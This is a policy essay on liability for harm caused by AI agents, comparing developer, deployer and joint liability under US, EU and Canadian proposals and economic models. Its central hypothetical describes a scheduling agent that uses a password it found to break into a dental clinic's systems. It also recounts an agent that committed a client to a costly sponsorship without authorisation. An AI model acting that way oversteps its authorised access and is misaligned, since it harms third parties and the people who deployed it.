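Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a bill along these lines as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties, such as the dental clinic, to sue developers. Another discussion draft in Congress, the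 SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The usual reason for making the developer pay is that liability belongs with those who best understand how the systems work. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, made this argument to a Commons committee, adding that nobody can expect a teenager to know a model's dangers (Parliament of Canada, *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). The argument is convincing when the user is a teenager, but a hospital has an IT department and can reasonably be expected to know what its agent has access to.

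The developer also has the money, and one change to its model could protect every clinic that any customer's agent might otherwise enter. These reasons grow stronger as the possible harm grows. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. One reason it gives is that no victim or deployer could absorb such a loss. That reason is weaker for a loss of C$80,000, which a hospital could absorb.

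The main weakness of this design is that the developer controls only part of the risk. It has never seen the hospital's mailbox and does not know that someone switched off the approval setting. If the firm and the hospital never have to pay for a break-in, they have less reason to take easy precautions such as leaving that setting on.

The developer could respond by requiring the firm, by contract, to reimburse it. But a firm with only C$10,000 and no insurance could reimburse no more than C$10,000. A large developer might also impose such terms on customers that did nothing to cause the harm. A companion model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would therefore void any contract between businesses that shifts a frontier developer's liability onto others. That would protect the six-person firm from a bad bargain, but would also stop the developer from offering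 a lower price to a firm that accepts responsibility for its own access settings.

A developer-only rule also needs a definition of "developer". The product liability model treats the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the AI model. The six-person firm made the break-in possible by connecting the AI model to a mailbox, but it did not alter the model, so the developer would remain the manufacturer.

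### Making the deployer pay

If the hospital alone is liable, the clinic can find the defendant much more easily, because the intruder logged in from the hospital's network. The clinic might need months to learn which company had trained the model. The hospital is also in Canada, unlike most leading developers. Kristie Carrier of New Brunswick sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced her daughter's suicidal thoughts (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*, 2026). A dental clinic is unlikely to sue in California over C$80,000.

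The Air Canada chatbot case had a similar result under existing law, since the passenger could claim from the airline without knowing who had built the chatbot.

One could also argue that the hospital is the equivalent of the pipeline company, because it decided to run the agent and can switch it off at any moment. The pipeline rule doesn't make the steel mill pay for a leak, even though the mill made the pipe. But a pipeline company can inspect its steel and refuse a bad batch, while a hospital has no practical way to discover that a model tends to use passwords it finds. Suppose the same flaw causes one break-in at each of 500 hospitals, and each break-in costs C$80,000. The total loss is C$40 million, but each hospital sees only its own share and may blame bad luck. The developer could see the pattern and correct the flaw, but if only the hospitals were liable, it would pay nothing unless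 its customers complained or left.

Some American proposals would protect developers more deliberately. A U.S. Senate bill, the RISE Act of 2025, would give developers immunity in some cases where a "learned professional" uses their product to provide professional services. The immunity would not cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It fits the radiologist's image reader but is a poor fit for the scheduling agent, because booking an operating room is clerical work and no professional reviewed what the agent did.

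Deployers can also be too poor to pay. A hospital probably has insurance, but a one-person business that runs the same agent may have almost nothing. If the law makes that person the only defendant, a clinic harmed by the agent could recover almost nothing, even with a perfect claim.

### Joint liability with recourse

Under joint liability, the clinic can collect the whole C$80,000 from any of the three organisations, and whoever pays can then seek contributions from the other two. The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced in autumn 2026 also covers more than one party. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. However, the bill keeps a fault test for developers, who would be liable if they failed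 to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. American states also differ on how to treat developers and operators. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some propose joint liability, while others would protect companies that follow a recognised set of risk management practices.

Dividing liability is hard under a no-fault rule. The pipeline statute divides liability for fault by degree of fault, and if nobody was at fault, the pipeline company bears the cost. In a 2020 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission for a law that would have made the operators of high-risk AI systems strictly and jointly liable, with each operator's final share depending on its control over the risk rather than its fault. "Operators" included the "frontend" operator, here the hospital, and a "backend" operator that continuously shapes and supports the technology,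 which would probably be the developer.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes to divide responsibility by finding where the agent departed from the task a person gave it. One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman had authorised the goal but not that way of reaching it. Yao would use the log of their actions as the main evidence of where the agent departed from the task.

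The hospital's log would show that staff asked for a schedule and never discussed the dental clinic, and that the hospital had switched off the step at which somebody might have noticed the problem. A court could use both facts to divide responsibility, but it would still have to decide what percentage each party should bear.

Suppose it assigns 20% to the hospital, 50% to the firm and 30% to the developer. The firm owes C$40,000 but can pay only C$10,000. The table shows who ends up bearing the loss, before legal costs.

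| C$ thousand | Clinic | Hospital | Firm | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Deployer only | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Each pays only its own share | 30 | 16 | 10 | 24 |
| Joint liability, clinic collects from developer | 0 | 16 | 10 | 54 |
| Joint liability, clinic collects from hospital | 0 | 46 | 10 | 24 |

If the firm can't pay its C$30,000, joint liability protects the clinic by making a party that can pay cover it. But whether the hospital bears that C$30,000 then depends on whom the clinic chooses to sue. A statute could instead split the shortfall between the hospital and the developer in proportion to their own shares, so that the hospital would pay C$28,000 in total and the developer C$42,000. Under either rule, the fees for three sets of lawyers might exceed the bill.

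The closest copy of the pipeline rule would avoid most of that. It would make one party pay first and let that party recover money from the others only if they were careless. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer is the better choice, since it can record every request and cut off a dangerous customer. To help the clinic find the developer, the law could require the hospital to name the developer within a month or pay the claim itself. The EU already has a similar rule for distributors who cannot say where a defective product came from.

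### What the main laws and bills provide

Most American proposals that favour making the developer liable also allow some claims against the deployer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* states that, under Senator Dick Durbin's bill, a deployer counts as a developer if it substantially modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses it. A deployer sued by a victim could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A deployer such as a hospital would therefore be a backup payer. The bill would also require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States, presumably so that victims have someone to serve with a claim.

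| Law or bill | Who pays | For what | Is fault required? | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (US) | Developer | Harm caused by its agents | No | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (US) | Developer and operator | Hacking by AI agents | Yes, for developers | Introduced, autumn 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Developer, sometimes deployer | Defective AI products | For some claims, such as careless design | Introduced, September 2025 |
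| Senate Bill 358 (Rhode Island) | Developer | Conduct that would be a tort if a person did it, and that no user or modifier intended or could foresee | No fault by the developer | Introduced in 2025, no sign of enactment |
| Assembly Bill 5607 (New Jersey) | Chatbot provider | Harm from chatbots, treated as products | Depends on the type of defect | Assembly Appropriations Committee, October 2026 |
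| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Manufacturer, including makers of software and components | Injury and some private losses from defective products | No, but the product must be defective | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Developer or user at fault | Harm from AI systems | Yes, with help in proving it | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| European Parliament text of 2020 | Operators | Harm from listed high-risk systems | No | Never became law |

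EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a bill, based partly on EPIC's own model, that sets content and privacy requirements for chatbots and allows product liability claims against their providers. Because the bill is limited to chatbots, it would do little for the clinic, which was harmed by a scheduling agent.

Yao notes that under California's Assembly Bill 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law does not settle which of those companies should pay.

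The European Parliament's text is the closest in the table to the pipeline rule. Operators of high-risk systems could not escape liability by proving they had been careful, although they could plead *force majeure*, an extraordinary event beyond anyone's control. They had to carry insurance, and their liability was limited to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. These limits are far below the pipeline rule's C$1 billion, and they suit harm such as a robot injuring a patient much better than harm such as an agent disabling a city's hospitals.

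Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, will have the widest practical effect of these texts. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The six-person firm would be the manufacturer of the scheduling agent, and the model's developer could also be liable as the maker of a defective component. The hospital would not be liable under the directive merely for using the agent.

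Yet the clinic would get nothing from any of them, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. A patient whose health suffered because the clinic lost her records could claim if the agent was defective and caused her injury. The directive also keeps a "development risk" defence, under which a manufacturer avoids liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it marketed the product or still controlled it. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer would struggle to use it for an agent that misuses a password, because several developers have published accounts of similar behaviour. But the defence might succeed for a new kind of failure, and the pipeline rule would help victims most in those cases.

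Canada has no comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated high-impact AI systems, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have procedures for users in crisis. The Canadian Press reported that the new digital safety regulator would take about 18 months to set up after the bill is approved. These duties might prevent some harm, but they do not determine who would pay the dental clinic.

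Parliament could name the payer for a cross-border pipeline because such pipelines are under federal authority. Liability between private parties is otherwise mostly a provincial matter in Canada. A federal rule for AI would need its own constitutional basis. Without one, each province would have to choose the payer.

### Open-weight models

The hospital case becomes harder if the firm uses an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Suppose the firm downloads such a model for free, fine-tunes it on old hospital schedules and runs it on a rented server. The publisher of the weights does not know that the firm exists and cannot see the agent's activity, correct its behaviour or switch it off.

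Kahn lists the possible loss of open models among the drawbacks of strict liability. Suppose 10,000 firms use a model and, each year, one in a thousand causes a break-in that costs C$80,000. The annual loss is C$800,000. A developer that sells access can cover it by charging each firm another C$80 a year. A publisher of free weights has no customers to charge, so it would have to pay the C$800,000 itself each year and would probably stop releasing them.

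Full liability could lead a publisher to stop releasing a model that does more good than harm, because the publisher would pay for the harm without receiving the benefits. If each of the 10,000 firms saves C$1,000 a year, the model produces C$10 million of benefits and C$800,000 of harm, but the publisher would bear only the C$800,000 and so would end the release. The harm could easily exceed the benefits for a model that is very good at hacking, because a single user could do far more damage than everyone else saves. Kahn notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models. Altman has a commercial interest here, since OpenAI earns its money mainly from models it does not give away, but open weights do make misuse harder to stop.

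The law could instead make whoever deploys the open model liable. The EU directive comes close to this. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. The six-person firm would therefore be liable for defects in the model it had downloaded. The exemption may not cover every open-weight model, since some licences restrict who may use the weights or for what purpose, and a large company may publish weights as part of its business.

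This also matches the pipeline rule, which does not make the company pay for what customers do with delivered oil. The comparison fits a publisher of weights better than a developer that runs its own model, because the publisher has no further contact with people once they download the weights.

Exempting publishers from liability without fault has two drawbacks. Some people who run open models will be anonymous or have no money, so their victims will go uncompensated. And a developer could escape the stricter rule for hosted models by publishing the weights instead, which would reward it for giving up control. Publishers should at least remain liable in negligence, for example if they release a model without testing whether it can break into computers.

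Ending a developer's liability once someone else modifies its model would not solve the problem. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability model, a change to an AI model relieves the original developer only if the change is both substantial and unforeseeable. Removing an open model's safeguards may be a substantial change, but any publisher can foresee that somebody will do it. The publisher would therefore often remain liable for the use it can least control. If legislators want that result for the most dangerous models, naming those models in the law would be clearer than leaving courts to infer the result from the word "unforeseeably".

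### Would developers take over their customers' businesses?

Kahn also worries that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Suppose the scheduling firm pays the developer C$1,000 a year for access to the model, and the firm's agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a break-in that costs C$80,000. Under a developer-only rule, the developer would expect to pay C$4,000 a year in damages, four times what it receives from the firm. It could refuse to serve the firm and instead sell its own scheduling agent to the hospital, with the approval setting permanently on.

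The developer could also keep the firm as a customer and raise the price. If the approval setting cuts the chance of a break-in to 1%, the expected damages fall to C$800, and the developer could offer a much lower price to firms that keep the setting on. Taking over the business makes sense mainly if the developer cannot check whether firms keep it on. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can often check, at least in part, because the agent's requests pass through those servers.

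Developers have reasons besides liability to compete with their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents that compete with those other companies build on their models, and they began doing so without a strict liability rule. Such a rule might speed up this trend, but it would be hard to tell by how much.

Making the hospital pay instead would not protect the small firm. A cautious hospital would ask its supplier to promise reimbursement, and that promise is worth far more from a large developer than from a firm with C$10,000. Joint liability creates the same pressure, because the richer defendants know they will have to cover the firm's share. The firm's size puts it at a disadvantage under all three designs, unless it can buy insurance that its customers and suppliers trust.

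## How liability without fault changes a developer's decisions

Making the developer pay the dental clinic's C$80,000 moves a loss that has already happened, but a company that expects to pay for break-ins also has a reason to prevent them. Negligence law already gives it that reason if it would otherwise be careless, because careless companies have to pay. Anyone who argues for dropping fault on the basis of incentives therefore has to show what incentive strict liability adds.

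### Care and activity level

Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) separates the decision about how carefully to carry on a risky activity from the decision about how much of it to do, which he called the activity level. A driver's activity level is the number of miles driven. An AI developer's could be the number of agents it runs, the number of customers it supplies, or whether it releases a model at all.

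Under negligence, a driver who takes due care never pays for an accident, so when she decides whether to make a trip, she has no financial reason to consider the small chance of hitting a pedestrian despite her care. Under strict liability she pays for every accident she causes. She still takes any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and she also gives up trips that are worth less to her than the harm she can expect to cause.

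Let x be the level of care, y the activity level, and l(x) the expected harm from each unit of activity. Let a(x, y) be what the activity is worth to the injurer after the cost of care. The net benefit to society is then a(x, y) − y·l(x). Under strict liability the injurer pays y·l(x), so whatever is best for her is also best for society. Under negligence, an injurer who meets the required standard of care pays nothing and considers only a(x, y). She increases y until one more unit is worth nothing to her, but society would be better off if she stopped when one more unit was worth l(x), the harm it is expected to cause.

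For a business, the effect works through prices. If taxi firms do not pay for the accidents that happen despite due care, fares are too low and people take too many taxis. The result is different when the victims are the firm's own customers and know the risk, because they treat it as part of the price. The clinic is not a customer, so no price it pays reflects the risk from somebody else's AI agent.

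Courts could in theory include the activity level in the standard of care, but they would then have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, and Shavell doubted that they could. He added that negligence also gives firms too little reason to do anything else courts leave out of the standard, such as research into safety technology. For AI, this research may matter more than the number of agents. A court can blame a developer for not using a known method of keeping agents within bounds, but it can hardly blame one for failing to invent a better method. Under strict liability, the developer would save money by inventing one because it would have less harm to pay for.

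The result depends on strong assumptions, including that lawsuits cost nothing and that injurers care only about average outcomes. It also changes if victims can reduce harm by doing less themselves. Shavell proved that in that case no rule based on the parties' care and the victim's losses can lead both sides to the right activity level, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. The choice of rule then depends on whose activity is more worth reducing. For AI agents and dental clinics the choice is easy, because nobody wants clinics to prevent break-ins by offering fewer appointments.

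### A worked example

Suppose a company can deploy an AI agent that earns C$7 million a year. The agent has a 2% chance each year of causing strangers a loss of C$500 million. The company can spend C$3 million a year to have people approve the agent's riskier actions, which cuts the chance to 1%.

The precaution costs C$3 million and lowers the expected loss from C$10 million a year to C$5 million, so a court would presumably require it. But even with the precaution, the deployment earns C$7 million and costs C$8 million, counting both the precaution and the expected loss, so society would be better off without the deployment.

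The first table assumes that the company can pay any judgment in full. Under the two-tier rule, which is the Canadian one, the company is liable up to a limit (here C$200 million) even if it is not at fault, and its liability is unlimited if it is at fault.

| C$ million a year | Company's gain with precaution | Company's gain without precaution | What the company does | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
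| Negligence | +4 | −3 | Deploys with precaution | −1 |
| Strict liability, no limit | −1 | −3 | Does not deploy | 0 |
| Two-tier rule | +2 | −3 | Deploys with precaution | −1 |

Under negligence the careful company keeps C$4 million a year, and strangers bear an expected loss of C$5 million. Only strict liability without a limit stops the deployment. The two-tier rule gives the company a strong reason to take care, because a careless company owes the full C$500 million, but it charges a careful company for only part of the remaining harm.

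The size of the limit determines how much of Shavell's activity-level effect remains. In this example, a careful company would stop deploying the agent once the limit passed C$400 million, because a 1% chance of paying more than that is an expected loss greater than its C$4 million gain. A C$1 billion limit, like the one for the largest oil pipelines, would exceed the whole loss, so it would have the same effect as unlimited strict liability.

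Now suppose the company has only C$200 million. It cannot lose more than that, however great the harm.

| C$ million a year | Company's gain with precaution | Company's gain without precaution | What the company does | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | +4 | +3 | Deploys with precaution | −1 |
| Strict liability, no limit | +2 | +3 | Deploys without precaution | −3 |
| Two-tier rule | +2 | +3 | Deploys without precaution | −3 |

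Strict liability now gives the company less reason to take the precaution than negligence does. The precaution costs C$3 million a year. Under strict liability it saves the company only C$2 million a year, by halving the chance of losing C$200 million, so the company doesn't take it. Under negligence, the same precaution frees the company from liability altogether, which saves C$4 million a year, so the company pays for it.

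### When a court cannot see the precaution

Both tables assume that a court can always tell whether the company took the precaution. Shavell made the same assumption in 1980 and said he did so for ease of exposition. It is reasonable for an approval setting, which is either on or off, but much less so for something like how long engineers spent looking into a worrying test result before a release. Even when the facts are clear, Eastland reports, there are few precedents on how careful companies have to be when they develop AI tools.

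If courts can never tell whether a company took the precaution, a company under a negligence rule skips it and keeps the whole C$7 million, at a net cost to society of C$3 million. Strict liability without a limit still stops a company that can pay in full, since the court need not know what precautions it took. Under the two-tier rule, the upper tier never applies, so the company owes at most C$200 million whether or not it was careful. It therefore deploys without the precaution and gains C$3 million instead of C$2 million.

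Courts will more often find some careless companies at fault and miss others. Under a negligence rule, a company that can pay in full will take the precaution if its chance of being found at fault without it is above 30%. Under the two-tier rule, a chance of about 17% is enough. A careless company that escapes a finding of fault still has to pay C$200 million after an accident, so it gains less by skipping the precaution. This is an advantage of the Canadian design for AI, where fault will often be hard to prove.

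Under the two-tier rule, the company with only C$200 million skips the precaution however good the courts are. A negligence rule would make it take the precaution, but only if courts would find at least three in four careless companies at fault. The advantage of negligence in the second table therefore depends on courts being that reliable.

### Companies with too little to lose

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that such a company treats a liability larger than its assets as equal to them. His example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, partly because the utility has only a hundred million dollars to lose. The utility may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running. Shavell found that underspending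 on safety is a less severe problem under negligence, for the reason the second table illustrates.

How rich a company must be before it takes the precaution depends on the liability rule. This table extends the example to companies of different sizes, again assuming that courts can see whether a company took the precaution.

| Company's assets | Negligence | Strict liability, no limit | Two-tier rule, C$200 million limit |
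|---|---|---|---|
| Under C$150 million | No precaution | No precaution | No precaution |
| C$150–250 million | Precaution | No precaution | No precaution |
| C$250–300 million | Precaution | No precaution | Precaution |
| C$300–400 million | Precaution | Precaution | Precaution |
| Over C$400 million | Precaution | Does not deploy | Precaution |

The six-person scheduling firm has only C$10,000, so no liability rule gives it much reason to spend money on preventing a large loss. Strict liability leads only companies with more than C$400 million to give up a deployment that does more harm than good.

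Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than money, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) examines how much depends on that assumption. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so safety is a little cheaper for a company that may go bankrupt. The correction is small here. If the C$7 million and the C$3 million both pass through the company's accounts before any accident, it gains C$1.96 million under strict liability with the precaution and C$2.86 million without it, so it still skips the precaution. With a more expensive precaution or a more likely accident, the correction could be large enough to change its decision.

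Shavell found a flaw in each possible remedy. Minimum asset requirements keep out small companies that could have paid for the harm they would cause on average. Liability for parent companies works only if the parent has assets and can control the subsidiary. Criminal penalties deter people who have no money to lose, but are expensive to impose. Compulsory insurance can make a company pay for expected harm through its premiums, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that insurance weakens the company's incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe its precautions.

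A very large company can be judgment-proof too if the possible harm is large enough. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the system might kill two million instead. Liability could not be enforced at all if a system killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

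### Punitive damages for harm that nobody could pay for

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes adding punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, to awards in smaller cases. A developer would then pay in advance for catastrophes that no one could make it pay for afterwards. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers and deployers to expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause.

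Suppose a developer's agents break into ten dental clinics a year, at a cost of C$80,000 each. The tendency behind these break-ins also creates a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a C$1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of C$10 million a year. The developer could pay only a tiny fraction of C$1 trillion if the catastrophe happened. But if a court adds C$1 million in punitive damages to each of the ten awards, the developer pays the C$10 million before any catastrophe happens, and so has a reason to remove the tendency.

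The calculation depends on the estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, each clinic's award should exceed compensation by C$10 million instead of C$1 million. Experts do not agree even roughly on the most extreme risks. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade "low" but put it as high as 10%. A judge hearing a case about a corrupted booking database would be poorly placed to make a better estimate.

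A developer could also avoid the extra payments without making a catastrophe any less likely, for instance by teaching its agents to stay away from small businesses while leaving the underlying tendency unchanged. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepted that his plan might lead companies to eliminate such "warning shots" without doing much about the larger danger. He would therefore set high punitive damages only where preventing the small harm would also tend to prevent the large one. That principle is right, but to apply it a court must know why the agent broke in and whether the same cause could produce a disaster. Some catastrophes may also have no smaller version for which a court could award damages.

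Existing law is a further obstacle. American and Canadian courts normally reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, but Weil needs courts to award them against companies that may not have been careless. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that few awards far above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and C$1 million is more than twelve times the clinic's loss. A legislature could change the rule about conduct, but not the constitutional limit.

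The Canadian limit reduces what a careful company expects to pay for a very large loss, while Weil's proposal increases it. A legislature that wanted both would need to exempt punitive damages from the limit, and would have some difficulty justifying those damages against a careful developer.

### What happened when liability rules changed

Nobody has tested strict liability for AI developers, so the evidence comes from pipelines, factories and hazardous waste. The most relevant study is about the Canadian rule.

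Walls and Zheng, in *Empirical Analysis of Energy Pipeline Safety*, followed fourteen federally regulated pipelines month by month from 2006 to 2017. They compared the period before the Pipeline Safety Act came into force in June 2016 with the roughly eighteen months after it, controlling for factors such as each pipeline's age, length, diameter and flow. Serious accidents fell by 0.027 or 0.028 per pipeline per month, compared with an average of 0.031 over the whole period. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the rule eliminated nearly all serious accidents. Minor incidents did not change significantly.

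That reduction is too large to believe. The whole data set contains only 59 accidents. At the average rate, fourteen pipelines would have had about eight in eighteen months, so the finding depends on about seven accidents that did not happen. Every pipeline came under the Act at the same time, so there is no unaffected group to show what would have happened without it. In Walls and Zheng's own chart, accidents fall from mid-2010, six years before the Act took effect.

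The separate estimates for oil and gas are even less plausible, because they imply that pipelines avoided more accidents than they were having. The estimated fall for oil pipelines with the highest limit is 0.33 accidents a month, but oil pipelines averaged only 0.021 a month to begin with. For gas, the estimated fall is 0.051, against an average of 0.039. The study also does not address the fact that only three of the fourteen pipelines belonged to the C$1 billion class, and that the limits for the other classes did not take effect until July 2019, after the data end. Companies may have prepared for those limits in advance, but a rule that was not fully in force is unlikely to have caused such a large improvement.

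Pipeline companies that had to pay a larger share of their revenue into funds for closing their pipelines had more minor incidents. Walls and Zheng suggest that companies facing new costs may put off maintenance. If they are right, a charge that does not depend on a company's safety record could make the company less safe, which is a reason to tie what AI developers pay as closely as possible to the harm they cause.

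American hazardous-waste law provides a better comparison, because states changed their rules at different times. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin compared "mini-Superfund" laws, the state counterparts of the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites, across states and over time. They found that strict liability made unintended releases of pollution less frequent and less severe. This effect appears only when the analysis allows for the possibility that spills influence the law as well as the law influencing spills. States with many spills may be the most likely to adopt strict liability, which would make the rule look useless in a simple comparison. The correction is sensible, but it makes the result depend on how well the model explains why states chose their laws.

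The effect also varied with firm size. Small firms, which had less to lose, may have specialised in riskier processes. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, had earlier studied how companies avoid paying for diseases that appear long after workers are exposed to a hazard. A company can hand the dangerous task to a separate small firm, which may have no money or no longer exist by the time the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and thought the practice might be a significant problem. Alberini and Austin were less sure that more small firms had entered, because the number of small firms in their data had not necessarily grown.

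An AI developer could do the same thing more easily than a chemical company. It could license its model to a new six-person company and let that company run the riskiest agents, without having to build a separate plant. This is another reason to make the developer liable when the model runs on the developer's own servers.

The strongest of the four studies examines how a parent company's liability affects its subsidiaries' pollution. In 1998 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Bestfoods*, which gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Federal appeals courts had previously disagreed about how much protection parents had, so the decision changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries across these areas before and after the decision. It found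 that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection, and that the less solvent subsidiaries were responsible for the increase, as one would expect from the judgment-proof problem.

The subsidiaries polluted more because they invested less in reducing pollution, which Shavell would call a fall in care. There was no evidence that they changed how much they produced, which he would call their activity level. This is good evidence that companies take less care when somebody else bears the loss. It doesn't support the claim that liability changes how much of an activity companies carry on, which is the main thing strict liability is supposed to add to negligence. Chemical plants may be a poor guide to that question, though, because a plant is expensive to build and its owner has strong reasons to keep it running, whereas an AI developer can quickly cut the number of agents it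 runs.

### Benefits that the developer does not receive

In the worked example, strict liability rightly prevented the deployment because the agent earned C$7 million and cost C$8 million. But the agent may be worth more than it earns. Suppose it also helps find a cheaper way to make a drug, and patients who never deal with the company gain C$3 million a year. With the precaution, the deployment now has a net benefit to society of C$2 million a year. The company still loses C$1 million under unlimited strict liability, so it does not deploy the agent.

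Shavell's 1980 model includes the benefits to injurers, victims and customers, and his result holds for them, but the model leaves out benefits to anyone else. Customers who value the agent at more than its price are a smaller problem than they seem, because the company can often charge them more to cover its liability. If a thousand customers pay C$7,000 each but would pay C$8,500, the company can raise its price, take the precaution, pay for the harm and still make C$500,000. The objection is strongest for open research and free models, because their publishers have no price to raise.

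This argument supports subsidizing useful AI, but it doesn't obviously justify making strangers pay for it. If patients gain C$3 million from the agent, the public could contribute that amount. Under negligence, the dental clinics that the agent damages bear the expense instead. A limit on liability has a similar effect. In the example, the C$200 million limit reduces a careful company's expected payments from C$5 million to C$2 million a year, a C$3 million subsidy at the victims' expense. The subsidy equals the benefit to patients here only by coincidence. In practice, nobody sets liability limits by estimating benefits to outsiders, and a company whose agent benefits nobody else would receive the same subsidy.

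Many harms also escape liability because nobody can trace them or the company cannot pay, which encourages too much AI development. No one has the data to determine whether full liability for the remaining harms would, on balance, deter AI development too much.

### Would developers look for problems and report them?

A company that has to pay for every break-in it causes has a reason to prevent break-ins, but also a reason not to find out about those it fails to prevent. Suppose that victims of the company that can pay in full can trace a loss to its agent only half the time. Under strict liability, the company now gains C$2 million a year by deploying without the precaution and C$1.5 million by deploying with it. If better logs would raise the chance of tracing the loss to 90%, the company would lose money with or without the precaution, so it does better with poor logs. The danger is greatest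 with small losses, since somebody would surely investigate a loss of C$500 million.

The closest real case is an old one involving the chemical company DuPont, whose pollution eventually cost it around a billion dollars. Using internal documents from the lawsuits, Shapira and Zingales concluded in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* that polluting was the profitable choice given a reasonable estimate of the chance of being caught, even if prevention would have cost less than the harm to people's health. They ruled out ignorance and bad management as explanations. Liability, regulation and concern for its reputation all failed to stop the company. A larger award would have deterred DuPont only if it had expected a plaintiff to win one.

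Negligence is better than strict liability at encouraging careful developers to keep records, because the records are their defence. Under strict liability, the same records can help only the victim. But negligence may also discourage a developer from looking for flaws before an accident. A developer that tests a model, finds that it uses stolen passwords and releases it anyway will look much worse in court than one that never ran the test. Strict liability removes that worry because the developer owes the same amount whatever it knew, and a test that finds a flaw may save it money. The two-tier rule combines elements of both approaches, so records can help a company keep its liability limit if they show careful work, or help a victim overcome the limit if they show ignored warnings.

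A no-fault rule would also make hacking tests like OpenAI's and Anthropic's more expensive. A developer might respond by running fewer of them, or it might equally well run them on machines with no connection to the outside world. A legislature would want the second response, and a developer that expects to profit from knowing what its models can do will probably choose it.

Reporting duties address concealment more directly than any choice of liability rule. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that uncertainty about the duty's scope weakens it, and that companies also need stronger incentives to report voluntarily. Strict liability alone would weaken those incentives, which is another reason to remove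 the limit on liability for a company that hides an incident.

### Liability instead of regulation?

According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, prefer liability for AI companies to new safety rules. Sacks had earlier accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

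In September 2026, after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for government help in making AI development safer, Bessent said the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield". According to Pringle, Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident and said of the AI labs, "They can slow down any time they want to."

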